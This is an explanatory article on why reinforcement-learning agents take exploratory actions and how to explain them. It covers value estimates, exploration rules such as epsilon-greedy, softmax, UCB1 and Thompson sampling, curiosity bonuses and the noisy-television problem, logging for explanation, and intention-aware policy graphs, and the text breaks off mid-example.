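# Explaining the exploratory actions of reinforcement-learning agents

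## What exploration is, and why explanations by goals fail on it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Sometimes the agent takes an exploratory action, one that it currently rates below another. Exploratory actions give the agent experience of options it has rarely or never tried, which can improve its later choices. They are hard to explain to an onlooker because people mostly explain behaviour by naming a goal, and an exploratory action may serve none of the goals the onlooker can think of.

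Suppose a hospital delivery robot can reach a ward by two corridors, one it has used hundreds of times and one it has never entered. One morning, while delivering a parcel to the ward, it takes the unfamiliar corridor, and a nurse who passes it every day asks why.

### The robot's choice

An agent's state is the situation in which it must choose. Here, the robot is at the junction with a parcel for the ward, and its possible actions are to go straight on or turn left. After acting, it receives a reward, a number that the designers use to express how well things went. Suppose they give the robot 100 points for a delivery and take off one point for every second of the trip, so that a 40-second trip earns 60. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, rather than on this trip alone.

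The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy can be probabilistic. It might give "straight on" a probability of 0.95 and "left" a probability of 0.05, so the robot will not always do the same thing in the same state.

Many agents base their policy on value estimates. A value estimate is the agent's current guess of the total future reward that follows an action. If each delivery counts as a separate choice, that total is simply the reward for the trip, and the robot can estimate it by averaging the trips it has made. After each trip it adjusts the average for the corridor it took:

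new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (reward − old estimate)

Here n is the number of trips through that corridor, including the latest. If nine trips straight on have averaged 61 points and the tenth earns 51, the estimate moves to 61 + (51 − 61)/10 = 60. The agent has never taken the left corridor, so the estimate for that corridor is still the starting value the designers set, say 50. The greedy action is the one with the highest current value estimate, which here is going straight on.

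### Why an agent that is always greedy can stay stuck

Suppose the left corridor actually takes only 30 seconds and is worth 70 points. A robot that always takes the greedy action will probably never discover this, and will lose ten points on every delivery. The formula changes only the estimate for the corridor the robot has just used, so the left corridor's estimate stays at 50 while the robot keeps going straight on, which it will do as long as the corridor straight ahead averages more than 50.

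A single trial does not reliably fix this. If the robot had tried the left corridor once, on a day when a bed blocked the way and the trip took 55 seconds, its estimate for that corridor would be 45, and it would still avoid the corridor even though it is the better one.

A greedy agent, which always takes the option it rates highest, often misses the best one. One standard test consists of 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten options whose payoffs vary around averages that the agent must discover. Over 1,000 choices per problem, a greedy agent found the best option in only about a third of the problems. It earned about 1 point per choice, while the best possible was about 1.55. An agent that made one choice in ten at random usually found the best option, but it never took that option more than 91% of the time, because it kept making random choices even after finding it. However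 long such an agent has been learning, it still takes an option that it rates lower about nine times in a hundred.

An agent has to trade off exploiting what it has already learned, by taking the greedy action, against exploring, by taking another. An agent that only exploits can miss better options, and one that only explores never uses what it finds. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the task. If trip times never varied and the building never changed, the robot could try each corridor once and be greedy from then on. With very many options, a long search can lose more reward than it gains. Stanford HAI's *When “Greedy” Is Good* describes simulations in which an agent did well by trying each option in a random subset once and then keeping to the best. Even that method starts with exploration, though, and a robot in a hospital needs to keep exploring afterwards. Corridors fill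 up, and builders close and reopen them, so an estimate that was right in March may be wrong by June.

### Worse by the estimates, and still worth trying

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes exploration as trying "a priori non-optimal actions" in case one of them turns out better than the current best. "A priori" means according to the agent's estimates before it acts. The left turn is a priori suboptimal because 50 is less than 60. It remains so even if the trip then takes 30 seconds and earns 70, because the robot did not have that result when it turned.

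The turn can still be a good idea despite its lower estimate. The estimate of 50 is an average over possibilities. For example, the corridor might have a one-in-four chance of being worth 80 and a three-in-four chance of being worth 40. The robot should expect to lose ten points by turning left on this trip. But if the corridor turns out to be worth 80, the robot can use it for every later delivery, and if it is worth 40, the robot takes the loss once and goes back to its old route. Researchers call the expected gain from what an agent learns by taking an action the value of information. With enough deliveries still to come, that gain can easily exceed ten points.

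Some learning rules favour options whose worth is uncertain, while others only add randomness. Under the second kind, the robot would turn left just as often if it had already been down the left corridor a thousand times and found it slow. The exploratory action looks the same under both kinds of rule, which causes much of the difficulty in explaining it. We therefore can't infer from the turn alone that the robot went left because the corridor was worth trying.

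### How people explain behaviour

People have settled ways of answering ordinary questions like the nurse's. The psychologist Bertram Malle describes them in his folk-conceptual theory of behaviour explanation, which *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) sets out and tests in six studies. According to the theory, people cite causes for behaviour they take to be unintentional, and typically cite reasons for behaviour they take to be intentional. The same wish can be a reason or a cause. If Anne studies all night because she wants to do well in a test, her wish is her reason for choosing to study. If she is nervous because she wants to do well, the wish causes her nervousness, which she doesn't choose.

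A reason, in this theory, is something the agent believed or wanted, in the light of which it decided to act. Anyone who offers a reason explanation therefore makes two assumptions. One is subjectivity: the agent was aware of the reason and acted on it. Malle and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to explain Anne's inviting Ben to dinner by his help with painting her room, and then to add that she was not aware of his help. The other is rationality, by which the action must follow from the belief and the desire through a piece of practical reasoning:

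- X wanted O.
- X believed that doing A leads to O.
- Therefore X intended to do A.

People sometimes explain an action by citing what lay behind the agent's reasons, such as upbringing, character or culture. Malle calls this a causal history of reasons. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie has punished her son. She may well have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him, so the broken window is her reason. Her tyrannical character is part of the causal history, and it can help to explain the punishment even if she never thought of herself as a tyrant.

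A third kind, the enabling factor, explains how an intentional action succeeded rather than why the agent attempted it. Reasons are the most common of the three for intentional behaviour, making up about three in four explanations according to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, who draw on Malle's work.

| Kind of explanation | Behaviour it explains | What it cites | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
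| Cause | Unintentional | What brought the behaviour about | It swerved because a wheel slipped on the wet floor |
| Reason | Intentional | What the agent wanted and believed | It went straight on to get the parcel there quickly |
| Causal history of reasons | Intentional | What led to the agent's reasons | Its designers reward fast deliveries |
| Enabling factor | Intentional | What made the action succeed | It got through because the fire door stood open |

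Malle's theory is about how people explain other people's behaviour. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), an outline of doctoral research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, applies it to artificial agents because people tend to anthropomorphise them. It is reasonable to infer from this what listeners will expect to hear, but the robot may not contain anything for a reason explanation to describe, so each such explanation needs checking against how the robot actually chose.

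### Why "to deliver the parcel" is the wrong answer

The nurse's colleague might reply that the robot turned left to deliver the parcel. This sounds harmless, and the left corridor does lead to the ward. In Malle's scheme, the reply means that the robot wanted the parcel on the ward, believed that turning left leads there, and so turned left.

But the desire to deliver the parcel quickly gives the robot a stronger reason to go straight on than to go left. Its estimates are 60 for the familiar corridor straight ahead and 50 for the route on the left. The desire can explain why the robot was moving at all, but not why it went left rather than straight on, which is what the nurse asked. A listener who accepts the explanation will also conclude that the robot believed left was quicker. An engineer who can read the two estimates can see that this is false.

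The assumption of subjectivity may fail as well. If the policy chose the left turn at random, the parcel did not affect its choice of corridor, and a robot without a parcel would have been just as likely to turn left at the same junction.

An explanation by goals might still work if the goal is to find something out, since people explain one another's behaviour this way. Malle and colleagues' examples of reasons include a man who took heavy drugs at a party because he was curious what it would feel like. The nurse might accept a similar answer, that the robot wanted to know whether the left corridor is quicker. Whether she should accept it depends on the mechanism. If the robot turned because its rule gave extra weight to the corridor it had the least information about, then something in the robot at least resembles the reason. If it turned because of a random draw, the wish to find out belongs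 to the designers who put the draw there, and citing that wish describes the robot's history rather than its reasons.

### Actions that further no known goal

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues encounter this problem when they interpret an agent from the outside. They build a statistical model of the agent, called a policy graph (PG), from its recorded behaviour alone, without access to its reward or value estimates. The observer then proposes goals the agent might have, called desires, and the model gives the probability that the agent will fulfil each one from its present state. An action counts as intentional if it helps to further at least one desire. They allow for risk, since buying a lottery ticket is an intelligible way of trying to get money even though it will probably fail. But if an action neither raises the expected probability of fulfilling any desire nor offers an acceptable chance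 of raising it, they label the action unintentional "from the point of view of the PG and considered desires".

They add that this verdict is common for reinforcement-learning agents, and offer "vestigial exploration behaviour" as an explanation, meaning that the agent is still trying things out as it did in training.

That is a plausible suggestion, and the behaviour of the agent that chose at random one time in ten shows how such a habit can persist after it stops being useful. But they did not measure how often exploration is the cause, and their experiments show that much other behaviour can be given the same label. They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup, with desires such as putting an onion in a pot and serving the soup. In one kitchen, the agents that specialised in serving had an identifiable intention only 15% of the time.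 For most of the remaining time, they appeared to be idle rather than exploring.

They also looked closely at a single run by another agent. For about 80 steps, none of the proposed desires accounted for what it did. During that time, both pots were full of soup and the agent could do nothing useful until its partner passed it a plate. Later in the run, it stood beside the serving point with soup in hand and kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter instead of serving. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had never encountered that combination in training.

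Montese observes that methods that explain an agent by its goals generally assume that it pursues one goal, or the most probable of several. An agent that weighs two goals against each other can therefore look aimless when it is not. Montese's list of future work includes identifying the actions that are suboptimal for an agent's desires.

### Four accounts of one left turn

What the nurse saw is compatible with at least four stories, and the explainer has to tell them apart.

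The robot may have been exploring. It rated the left corridor at 50 and the other at 60, but its learning rule called for trying the lower-rated one.

The turn may instead have been a gamble. Suppose the ward needs the parcel within 35 seconds and the designers reward only deliveries that arrive in time. Going straight takes 40 seconds, which is too long. The left corridor is usually even slower, but one time in five it is clear and takes 25 seconds. Turning left will probably fail, but it is the only action that can succeed. The robot may already have accurate estimates of the corridor's travel times. The turn could earn the reward on this trip, and it would make sense even if the robot never made another delivery.

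The turn may also have been an error. A dirty sensor could have made the robot mistake one junction for another, or a software fault could have raised its estimate for the left corridor to 90. A software fault of this kind is awkward for an observer because the turn would be the greedy action according to the robot's own estimates, even though one of them was wrong.

Finally, the robot may have had a goal that nobody watching had thought of. There might be a charger in the left corridor, and the designers might deduct points when the battery runs flat. An observer whose list of goals contains only deliveries will see no purpose in the turn. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues advise anyone who finds a long stretch without apparent intention to ask whether the agent has a desire that the observer never declared.

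Each explanation calls for a different response. If the robot has a fault, it needs repair. If it was pursuing a goal missing from the observer's list, the robot needs nothing. If it was exploring, the hospital has to decide whether a robot that is still learning should carry urgent parcels. Someone who can read the robot's value estimates can narrow down the explanation, but the nurse sees only the turn. An exploring robot will have estimated a lower value for turning left than for going straight on, whereas a robot on its way to the charger will have estimated a higher one.

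## Finding out how the action was chosen

An engineer who wants to explain the left turn needs to know both the robot's value estimates and its exploration rule, the part of the program that determines when the robot departs from its greedy action. Several exploration rules are in common use, and the same action can have a different cause under each.

Suppose an agent can take action A, B or C, and estimates their values at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. It has tried A and B 100 times each, and C only 4 times. A is the greedy action, but the agent takes C.

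*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) starts from Sebastian Thrun's 1992 division of exploration into undirected and directed. Undirected exploration relies on chance and doesn't take into account what the agent has yet to learn. Directed exploration uses the agent's record of its own experience, such as how often it has tried each action, to steer it towards what it knows least about. The choice of C was directed if the agent would have been less likely to make it after already trying C 100 times, with its estimate of C's value still at 0.2.

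### Rules that add randomness

An epsilon-greedy agent takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it picks at random, with equal probability, from all the actions, including the greedy one. If ε is 0.1 and the actions are A, B and C, with A the greedy one, then B and C each have a probability of 0.1/3, or about 0.033, and A has the remaining probability of about 0.933.

This calculation uses neither C's estimate nor its visit count. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) criticise the rule in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* because it therefore wastes trials on actions that have almost no chance of being best. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a constant ε makes the total loss grow in proportion to n, the number of choices so far. They prove that the loss grows only logarithmically if ε instead shrinks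 roughly as 1/n. An explainer therefore needs the value of ε at the moment of the action, which may be far below its value at the start of training.

Some versions are harder to recognise from outside. Amin and colleagues describe one in which the agent repeats its random action for several steps. A robot following this rule might go a long way down the left corridor because of a single random pick, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for a plan.

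Under a softmax rule, the value estimates affect every action's chance:

probability of action a = e^(Q(a)/T) / (sum of e^(Q(b)/T) over all actions b)

Q(a) is the estimated value of action a, and T is a positive number called the temperature. With T = 0.5, the exponentials for A, B and C are 7.39, 4.95 and 1.49, which add up to 13.83. The probability of C is 1.49/13.83, or about 0.11, compared with 0.53 for A and 0.36 for B. If the agent had estimated C's value at 0.6 instead of 0.2, the probability of C would have been 0.21. Visit counts still don't affect the probabilities, so softmax is undirected too.

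High temperatures make all the actions almost equally likely, and the agent becomes greedy as the temperature approaches zero. Designers usually lower the temperature during training. At a temperature of 0.05, the agent in the example would take C about once in nine million choices.

A softmax agent draws every action, including A, from the same distribution, so it never switches between exploiting and exploring. An engineer can check whether an epsilon-greedy agent's action came from the random pick, but for a softmax agent can only say how probable the action was and how far its estimated value fell below the highest.

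Many agents learn the probabilities directly, using a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contrasts them with epsilon-greedy agents, whose randomness comes from an external mechanism on top of a policy that would otherwise always choose the same way. An agent that samples from its own policy needs no such addition. To stop it from settling on one action too early, designers often reward it for staying unpredictable. They train it to maximise

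expected reward + β × H, where H = −(sum of p(a) ln p(a) over all actions a)

H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and with three actions it is at most ln 3, or 1.10. For a single choice with fixed value estimates, the policy that maximizes the objective is softmax with temperature β. In the example, with β = 0.5, always taking A scores 1.0. The softmax policy has an expected value of 0.84, but its entropy of 0.94, multiplied by β, adds 0.47, for a total of 1.31. The agent sometimes takes C because the designers chose an objective that rewards variety.

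### Rules that favour uncertain actions

An upper confidence bound rule gives each action a score that combines its estimate with an allowance for uncertainty, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. The best-known version is UCB1, from Auer and colleagues:

score of action a = average reward of a + √(2 ln n / n(a))

Here n is the total number of choices so far and n(a) is the number of times the agent has taken a. The square root comes from a confidence interval. An action's true average very probably lies below its score, so the agent treats each action as if it were about as good as the evidence allows.

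After 204 choices, the allowance is 0.33 for A and B and 1.63 for C. The scores are 1.33, 1.13 and 1.83, and because the rule has no randomness, the agent is certain to take C. If C's average stays at 0.2, the agent takes it five times in a row, until its allowance has shrunk enough for A to lead again. The agent then takes A a little over twenty times before it tries C once more.

An engineer who knows only that a robot uses UCB cannot yet tell how strongly uncertainty affected its choice, because that depends on the size of the allowance relative to the rewards. Auer and colleagues prove their results for rewards between 0 and 1. If a delivery robot's estimates were 60 and 50 points, an allowance of 1.63 would have little effect on its choice, so its designers would have to enlarge the allowance to suit the larger rewards.

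In Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's true average reward. Before each choice, it draws one number from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore takes each action with the probability that this action is the best, given what it has observed (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*). If the rewards are successes and failures, the distribution for an action with S successes and F failures is a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1.

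For rewards on a continuous scale, *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (2026) uses a normal distribution around the current average, with variance 1/(n(a) + 1). In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.1 for A and B and 0.45 for C. The agent takes A with a probability of about 0.89, B with 0.07 and C with 0.04. It has already tried B 25 times as often as C, but it is still more likely to take B because B's estimate is so close to A's that 100 trials of each have not shown which is better.

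Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses the third action with probability 0.18 and almost never chooses the one with 400 successes, although both have succeeded 40% of the time. An epsilon-greedy agent would try these two equally often.

Researchers disagree about how to classify this rule. *Agent Spaces* (2021) classifies it as undirected because it explores through random outputs and does not aim at particular states. Amin and colleagues classify it as directed. Their classification is more useful for an explanation because the agent's uncertainty about C affects its choice. After 100 trials of C at the same average, the probability of taking it would drop from 0.04 to less than one in a million. But a random draw still decides each choice, so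 the explainer has to mention both the uncertainty and the draw.

| Rule | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability of C after 100 trials at the same estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Thompson sampling, normal distributions | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |
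| UCB1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Directed rules have a large theoretical advantage in tasks where an agent must string many actions together to reach anything new. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the experience that directed exploration needs can grow polynomially with the number of states, while undirected exploration generally needs exponentially more. The advantage can vanish in small problems. Auer and colleagues tested their rules against an epsilon-greedy agent on seven problems with two or ten options and no sequences of actions. The epsilon-greedy agent almost always did best when ε shrank at a well-chosen rate, but it did badly when the rate was poorly chosen. Random exploration is therefore a reasonable design for some tasks, and its presence in an agent doesn't indicate a fault.

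### Bonuses, curiosity and the noisy television

Designers can also build exploration into the reward. The agent receives a bonus for reaching something new or surprising, and it learns to maximise the sum of this bonus and the task reward. A simple bonus depends on the visit count n(a). In the example, a bonus of 3/√n(a) adds 0.3 to the estimates for A and B and 1.5 to the estimate for C. The totals are 1.3, 1.1 and 1.7, so the agent takes C.

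If the agent stores only the totals, C appears as its greedy action, and nothing shows that the agent expects just 0.2 from the task. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the agent had overrated C, or that C served some unknown goal.

Other bonuses depend on prediction. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and the bonus is larger the worse the prediction turns out. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

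bonus = −ln(probability that the model gave to what the agent then observed)

The bonus for going around the next corner is 0.01 if the model gave the view there a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. As the model improves, the bonus for visiting familiar places falls to almost nothing, and the agent goes elsewhere.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on such bonuses alone in 54 environments, mostly video games. In about three quarters of the Atari games, one version of the agent scored more points than an agent acting at random, although it received no reward for points. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the agent learned to stay alive because losing all its lives brought back a wall of bricks that it could already predict. To an observer, it would have seemed to want to win. But a desire to win would not explain why, when two curious agents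 played Pong against each other, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game software.

The noisy television is the best-known failure of these bonuses. If a screen shows one of 100 channels at random, even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 0.01, so every change of channel earns a bonus of 4.6, however long the agent has been watching. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

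*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces the failure to a confusion between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for both. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of experience and shrinks as the agent gains more, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which no amount of experience removes.

How much harm this does varies. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as much of its time in the room with the television as a comparison agent without the bonus, even after it had found the goal. But adding the television lowered its success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the comparison agent. The agent in that experiment could not affect the screen. *CIG* (2026) describes tests in which the agent can trigger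 the noise itself, because part of its view changes at random each time it performs an otherwise useless "drop" action. An agent that maximises prediction error could collect bonuses this way indefinitely without exploring the task.

Someone explaining the agent's behaviour can then treat the bonus much like a goal. The agent goes out of its way to reach the television, stays there and comes back, and if someone moved the television it would probably learn to go to the new place. But it is false to say that the agent is there to learn something, because there is nothing to learn. The designers wanted the agent to gather information and rewarded it using a measure that usually goes along with information, but in front of the screen the bonus stays high even though the agent gains no information.

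One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a bonus in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* develops another. Since the agent never gets better at predicting the screen, it should soon stop earning a bonus for watching it. The bonus's input matters too. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests several bonuses on a grid whose cells show learnable patterns in one half and noise in the other. One novelty bonus appears in two versions, one that takes the agent's position as input and one that takes the picture on display. Noise in the picture can attract only an agent whose bonus depends on the picture, so naming the bonus would not be enough to explain why the agent lingered.

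Calling an agent curious suggests a particular mechanism, and many agents that explore have nothing like it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, identifies four ingredients of curiosity in the research tradition: a model that makes predictions, updates to that model from current experience, a reward for improving it, and choices that depend on that reward. An epsilon-greedy agent has none of them. UCB1 is closer to the everyday idea of curiosity because it directs the agent toward the options it has the least information about, but it also has no reward for improving predictions.

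### How exploration outlasts its use

Once designers stop updating an agent, it can no longer learn from its actions unless it has a memory that lets it adapt during a task. It may still take actions that it rates below others. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspected this "vestigial" exploration in their agent.

The most direct cause of exploratory actions after training is that the agent still samples its actions. Designers can set ε to zero in an ε-greedy agent, but an agent that learned a set of action probabilities has no separate exploration mechanism to remove. Someone must decide whether it keeps sampling from those probabilities or always takes the most probable action (greedy deployment).

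*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examined how researchers make this decision on ProcGen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. Of twelve published codebases, eleven tested agents on levels they had not trained on. All eleven sampled the actions of agents that learn probabilities, and in nine the test code inherited the sampling from a default setting or from the training code, with no explicit choice. Keshari also warns that a program can be labelled deterministic and still sample at every step, so an explainer should read the code and not rely on the name of a setting.

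The choice can change behaviour greatly. Keshari trained agents on eight of the games with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for learning action probabilities, and ran identical copies both ways on 100 new levels. The table gives the agents' average scores on five of the games, and those of a player that presses buttons at random.

| Game | Random player | Trained agent, sampled actions | Trained agent, greedy actions |
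|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In miner, greedy agents did worse than random play in all six training runs, while sampling agents did five times as well as random play. In fruitbot, the greedy agents did better, again in all six runs. Keshari suggests that greedy agents do badly in miner because they can repeat a failing sequence of actions forever, whereas sampling agents eventually do something else and get free. A follow-up check was consistent with this explanation but did not establish it.

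If that is what happens, an explainer should not dismiss the sampled actions as useless. The agent learns nothing from them, so they no longer serve exploration, but it would play much worse without them. Keshari also cites earlier work in which researchers improved results on new levels by having the agent deliberately take exploratory actions.

Other agents behave almost identically whether they sample actions or always take the most probable one. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) tested an agent that chooses among scheduling methods for a factory, and the total time to finish the jobs was similar in both cases. Training had usually made one action so probable that sampling nearly always picked it. When two actions were about equally probable, the jobs took equally long with either.

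*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses agents whose policy consists of a definite action plus random noise. It proves that, under certain assumptions, designers can remove the noise after enough training and still have an optimal policy that respects the task's constraints. Keshari's agents learned a probability for each action rather than one definite action, and the most probable action may have been only slightly more likely than the next.

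Stopping training early leaves more of this spread. Keshari ran most agents for 8 million steps, which is few for these games, and many of their policies still gave the actions nearly equal probabilities. Three games also had runs of 25 million steps, with some other settings changed. The starpilot policies steadily became less random, while the heist policies hardly changed. More training would not always remove the randomness, because PPO's entropy bonus is designed to preserve some of it.

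Some of an agent's exploration may not need explaining. ProcGen has 15 actions, but many do the same thing in a given game. In miner, for instance, three of them move the player left. Keshari found that between 32% and 66% of the agents' entropy came from switching among actions with identical effects. Before asking why an agent took an unlikely action, an explainer should check whether that action's effect differed from the likely one's.

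Early exploration can also determine which action an agent keeps choosing. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that chooses among three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It is always greedy, begins with an estimate of 0.5 for each action and breaks ties at random. If it starts with the worst action, it has a 0.49 probability of succeeding on its first two tries. It then gets stuck on that action, like the robot that never tries the left corridor, because the action's estimate settles near 0.7 while the other two stay at 0.5.

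Algorithms that learn probabilities can pick up habits in a similar way. They make actions more probable when better-than-expected rewards follow, so a useless movement just before a success can become more probable too. In both cases, the agent's records show that it took its preferred action, and the current choice isn't random. Chance is part of the explanation only because it was part of the history that produced the habit.

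### What to record

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) is an early account of what an agent can record for later explanation. The agents record how often they visit each state, how often they take each action there, which state follows, and their value estimates. A program then picks out "interestingness elements" from this record, moments that may be worth showing to a person, such as rare situations or states in which the agent's choices vary a lot.

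To measure how much the choices vary, Sequeira and Gervasio divide the entropy of the action frequencies by its maximum. The result, called evenness, runs from 0 for an agent that always takes the same action to 1 for one that takes all actions equally often. In the three-action example, counts of 100, 100 and 4 give an evenness of 0.71. Sequeira and Gervasio read a high value as a sign that the agent is unsure what to do.

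That reading needs care because the counts cover the agent's whole history, and its current policy may be quite different. For the agent's next choice, the evenness is 0.26 under epsilon-greedy, 0.86 under softmax and 0 under UCB1. Low visit counts are also ambiguous. Sequeira and Gervasio note that an agent may rarely visit a state because it has not explored it enough, or because something so bad happened there that it learned to stay away.

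Users can collect the data during training or afterwards. Training data record the difficulties the agent met while learning, while later data better represent its final policy. Someone who wants to know whether an odd action is left over from exploration needs both kinds of data to check whether the agent did the same thing in training and what rule it was following at the time.

Visit counts and value estimates would show that C had rarely been tried and had a low estimated value, but not how the agent came to choose it. Finding that out requires additional log entries, made when the agent chooses.

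| Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Value estimates of all the actions | Whether the agent took its greedy action |
| Probabilities of all the actions | How unusual the action was for this agent |
| Visit counts or another measure of uncertainty | Whether a directed rule would have favoured the action |
| Bonus for each action, separate from the task reward | Whether the action was attractive for the task or for its novelty |
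| Random draws | Which part of the rule produced the action |
| Version of the policy, ε, temperature, and whether the agent was still learning | Which rule applied, and whether the action could still teach the agent anything |

Two random draws are enough to explain an epsilon-greedy agent's exploratory action. If ε is 0.1 and the first draw was 0.07, the agent picked at random because the draw was below ε, and the second draw selected C. With Thompson sampling, the log might contain draws of 0.97 for A, 0.85 for B and 1.04 for C. The agent chose C because its draw was the highest, and C's wide distribution made such a high draw possible.

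Designers can save space by storing the seed, the starting number from which a program generates all its random draws, and repeating the run later. This works only if they control every source of randomness. Keshari notes that ProcGen selects its test levels without a fixed seed unless the user sets one, so a second test of the same agent will use different levels. Prediction bonuses are also hard to reproduce because the model behind them keeps learning. A robot may earn a large bonus for entering a corridor on Monday and almost none by Friday. Unless someone saved Monday's model or its bonuses, an engineer cannot reconstruct why the robot went there.

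### Working without a log

If the log is missing but the agent still exists, an engineer can return it to the same state many times. If its choices vary although its inputs and memory are identical, it is sampling. The engineer can also read its current estimates and probabilities. These describe the agent at the time of the action only if it has not learned anything since, and even then the engineer cannot recover the random draw that selected the action.

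Someone who can only watch the agent has to rely on how often it takes each action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues estimate this in their policy graphs as the share of observed visits to a state in which the agent took each action. If the agent's value estimates in the three-action example stayed fixed, over 300 visits an epsilon-greedy agent would choose A, B and C about 280, 10 and 10 times, and a softmax agent about 160, 107 and 32 times. A UCB1 agent would choose C five times in a row and then return to it only occasionally.

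Detecting such patterns takes many observations. A single choice of C is 30 times as likely under UCB1 as under epsilon-greedy, but only someone who knows the agent's estimates and visit counts can calculate that ratio. Rare actions are also easy to miss. An epsilon-greedy agent has about a 50% chance of never taking C in 20 visits to the state, and about a 3% chance of never taking it in 100 visits.

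The observer's description of the states can also make an action look random when it isn't. A policy graph groups many real situations into one simplified state, such as "at the junction with a parcel". Suppose the robot turns left there on three mornings out of a hundred. It might be exploring at random, or it might always turn left when its battery is below 10%. An observer whose states leave out the battery would record the same 3% in both cases.

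## Testing the action against the agent's likely goals

An observer who has only recordings of an agent can still check whether an odd action brought it closer to a plausible goal. Using the intention-aware policy graphs of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the observer calculates the agent's probability of fulfilling that goal, or "desire", before and after the action and compares the two.

### From recordings to intention values

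The observer first describes each of the agent's states by a few features that a person can understand. For the delivery robot, these might be its location and whether it is carrying a parcel. For Overcooked, the simplest description that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried covers what the agent is holding, how far along each pot is, and the next move towards each kind of item. All states with the same feature values become one node of the graph.

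A program then uses the recordings to count how often the agent took each action at each node, and which node came next. If the robot was at the junction with a parcel 200 times and turned into the left corridor 10 times, that transition has a probability of 0.05. The full recordings are worth keeping because the observer will often want to change the description and count again.

Next, the observer proposes desires, each consisting of an action and the states in which the agent would want to perform it, such as releasing the parcel at the ward door. Each desire is a hypothesis, and the counts can provide evidence against it. If the robot often stands at the door with a parcel and never releases it, the observer should drop that desire.

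The program works backwards from here. Suppose each recording covers one trip, and the robot releases the parcel on 90% of its arrivals at the ward door. The door then has a value of 0.9. From the corridor straight ahead, the robot reaches the door 80% of the time, and on the other trips it finds the way blocked and returns to base. That corridor has a value of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The left corridor is blocked half the time, so its value is 0.45. At the junction, the robot goes straight 95% of the time and left 5% of the time, so the junction's value is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 0.45, or about 0.71.

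These numbers are the intention values. In any state where the agent cannot fulfil the desire immediately,

intention value = sum of (probability of each action and next state × intention value of that next state)

Real graphs contain loops, so the program follows paths backwards and ignores contributions below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. It also stops following a path once the agent has fulfilled the desire. Otherwise it would calculate the expected number of deliveries, which can exceed one.

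A high "intention" value means only that the agent will probably bring something about. HPAI-BSC, the Barcelona research group behind the method, explains that it does not assume that the agent itself keeps track of anything desirable.

Finally, the observer sets a commitment threshold, the minimum intention value needed to say that the agent intends to fulfil the desire. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

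### The test for a single action

To test an action, the observer calculates how much it changes the intention value on average:

expected change = (average intention value after the action) − (intention value before it)

An action counts as intentional if the expected change is positive for at least one desire that meets the threshold. Otherwise, the action may still be a gamble if it has some chance of raising the value. The observer decides whether the likelihood and size of the possible rise make the action intelligible. An action that passes neither test is apparently unintentional, as is any action in a state where no desire meets the threshold.

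Suppose there is one desire, its intention value is 0.50, the threshold is also 0.5, and the agent chooses among three actions.

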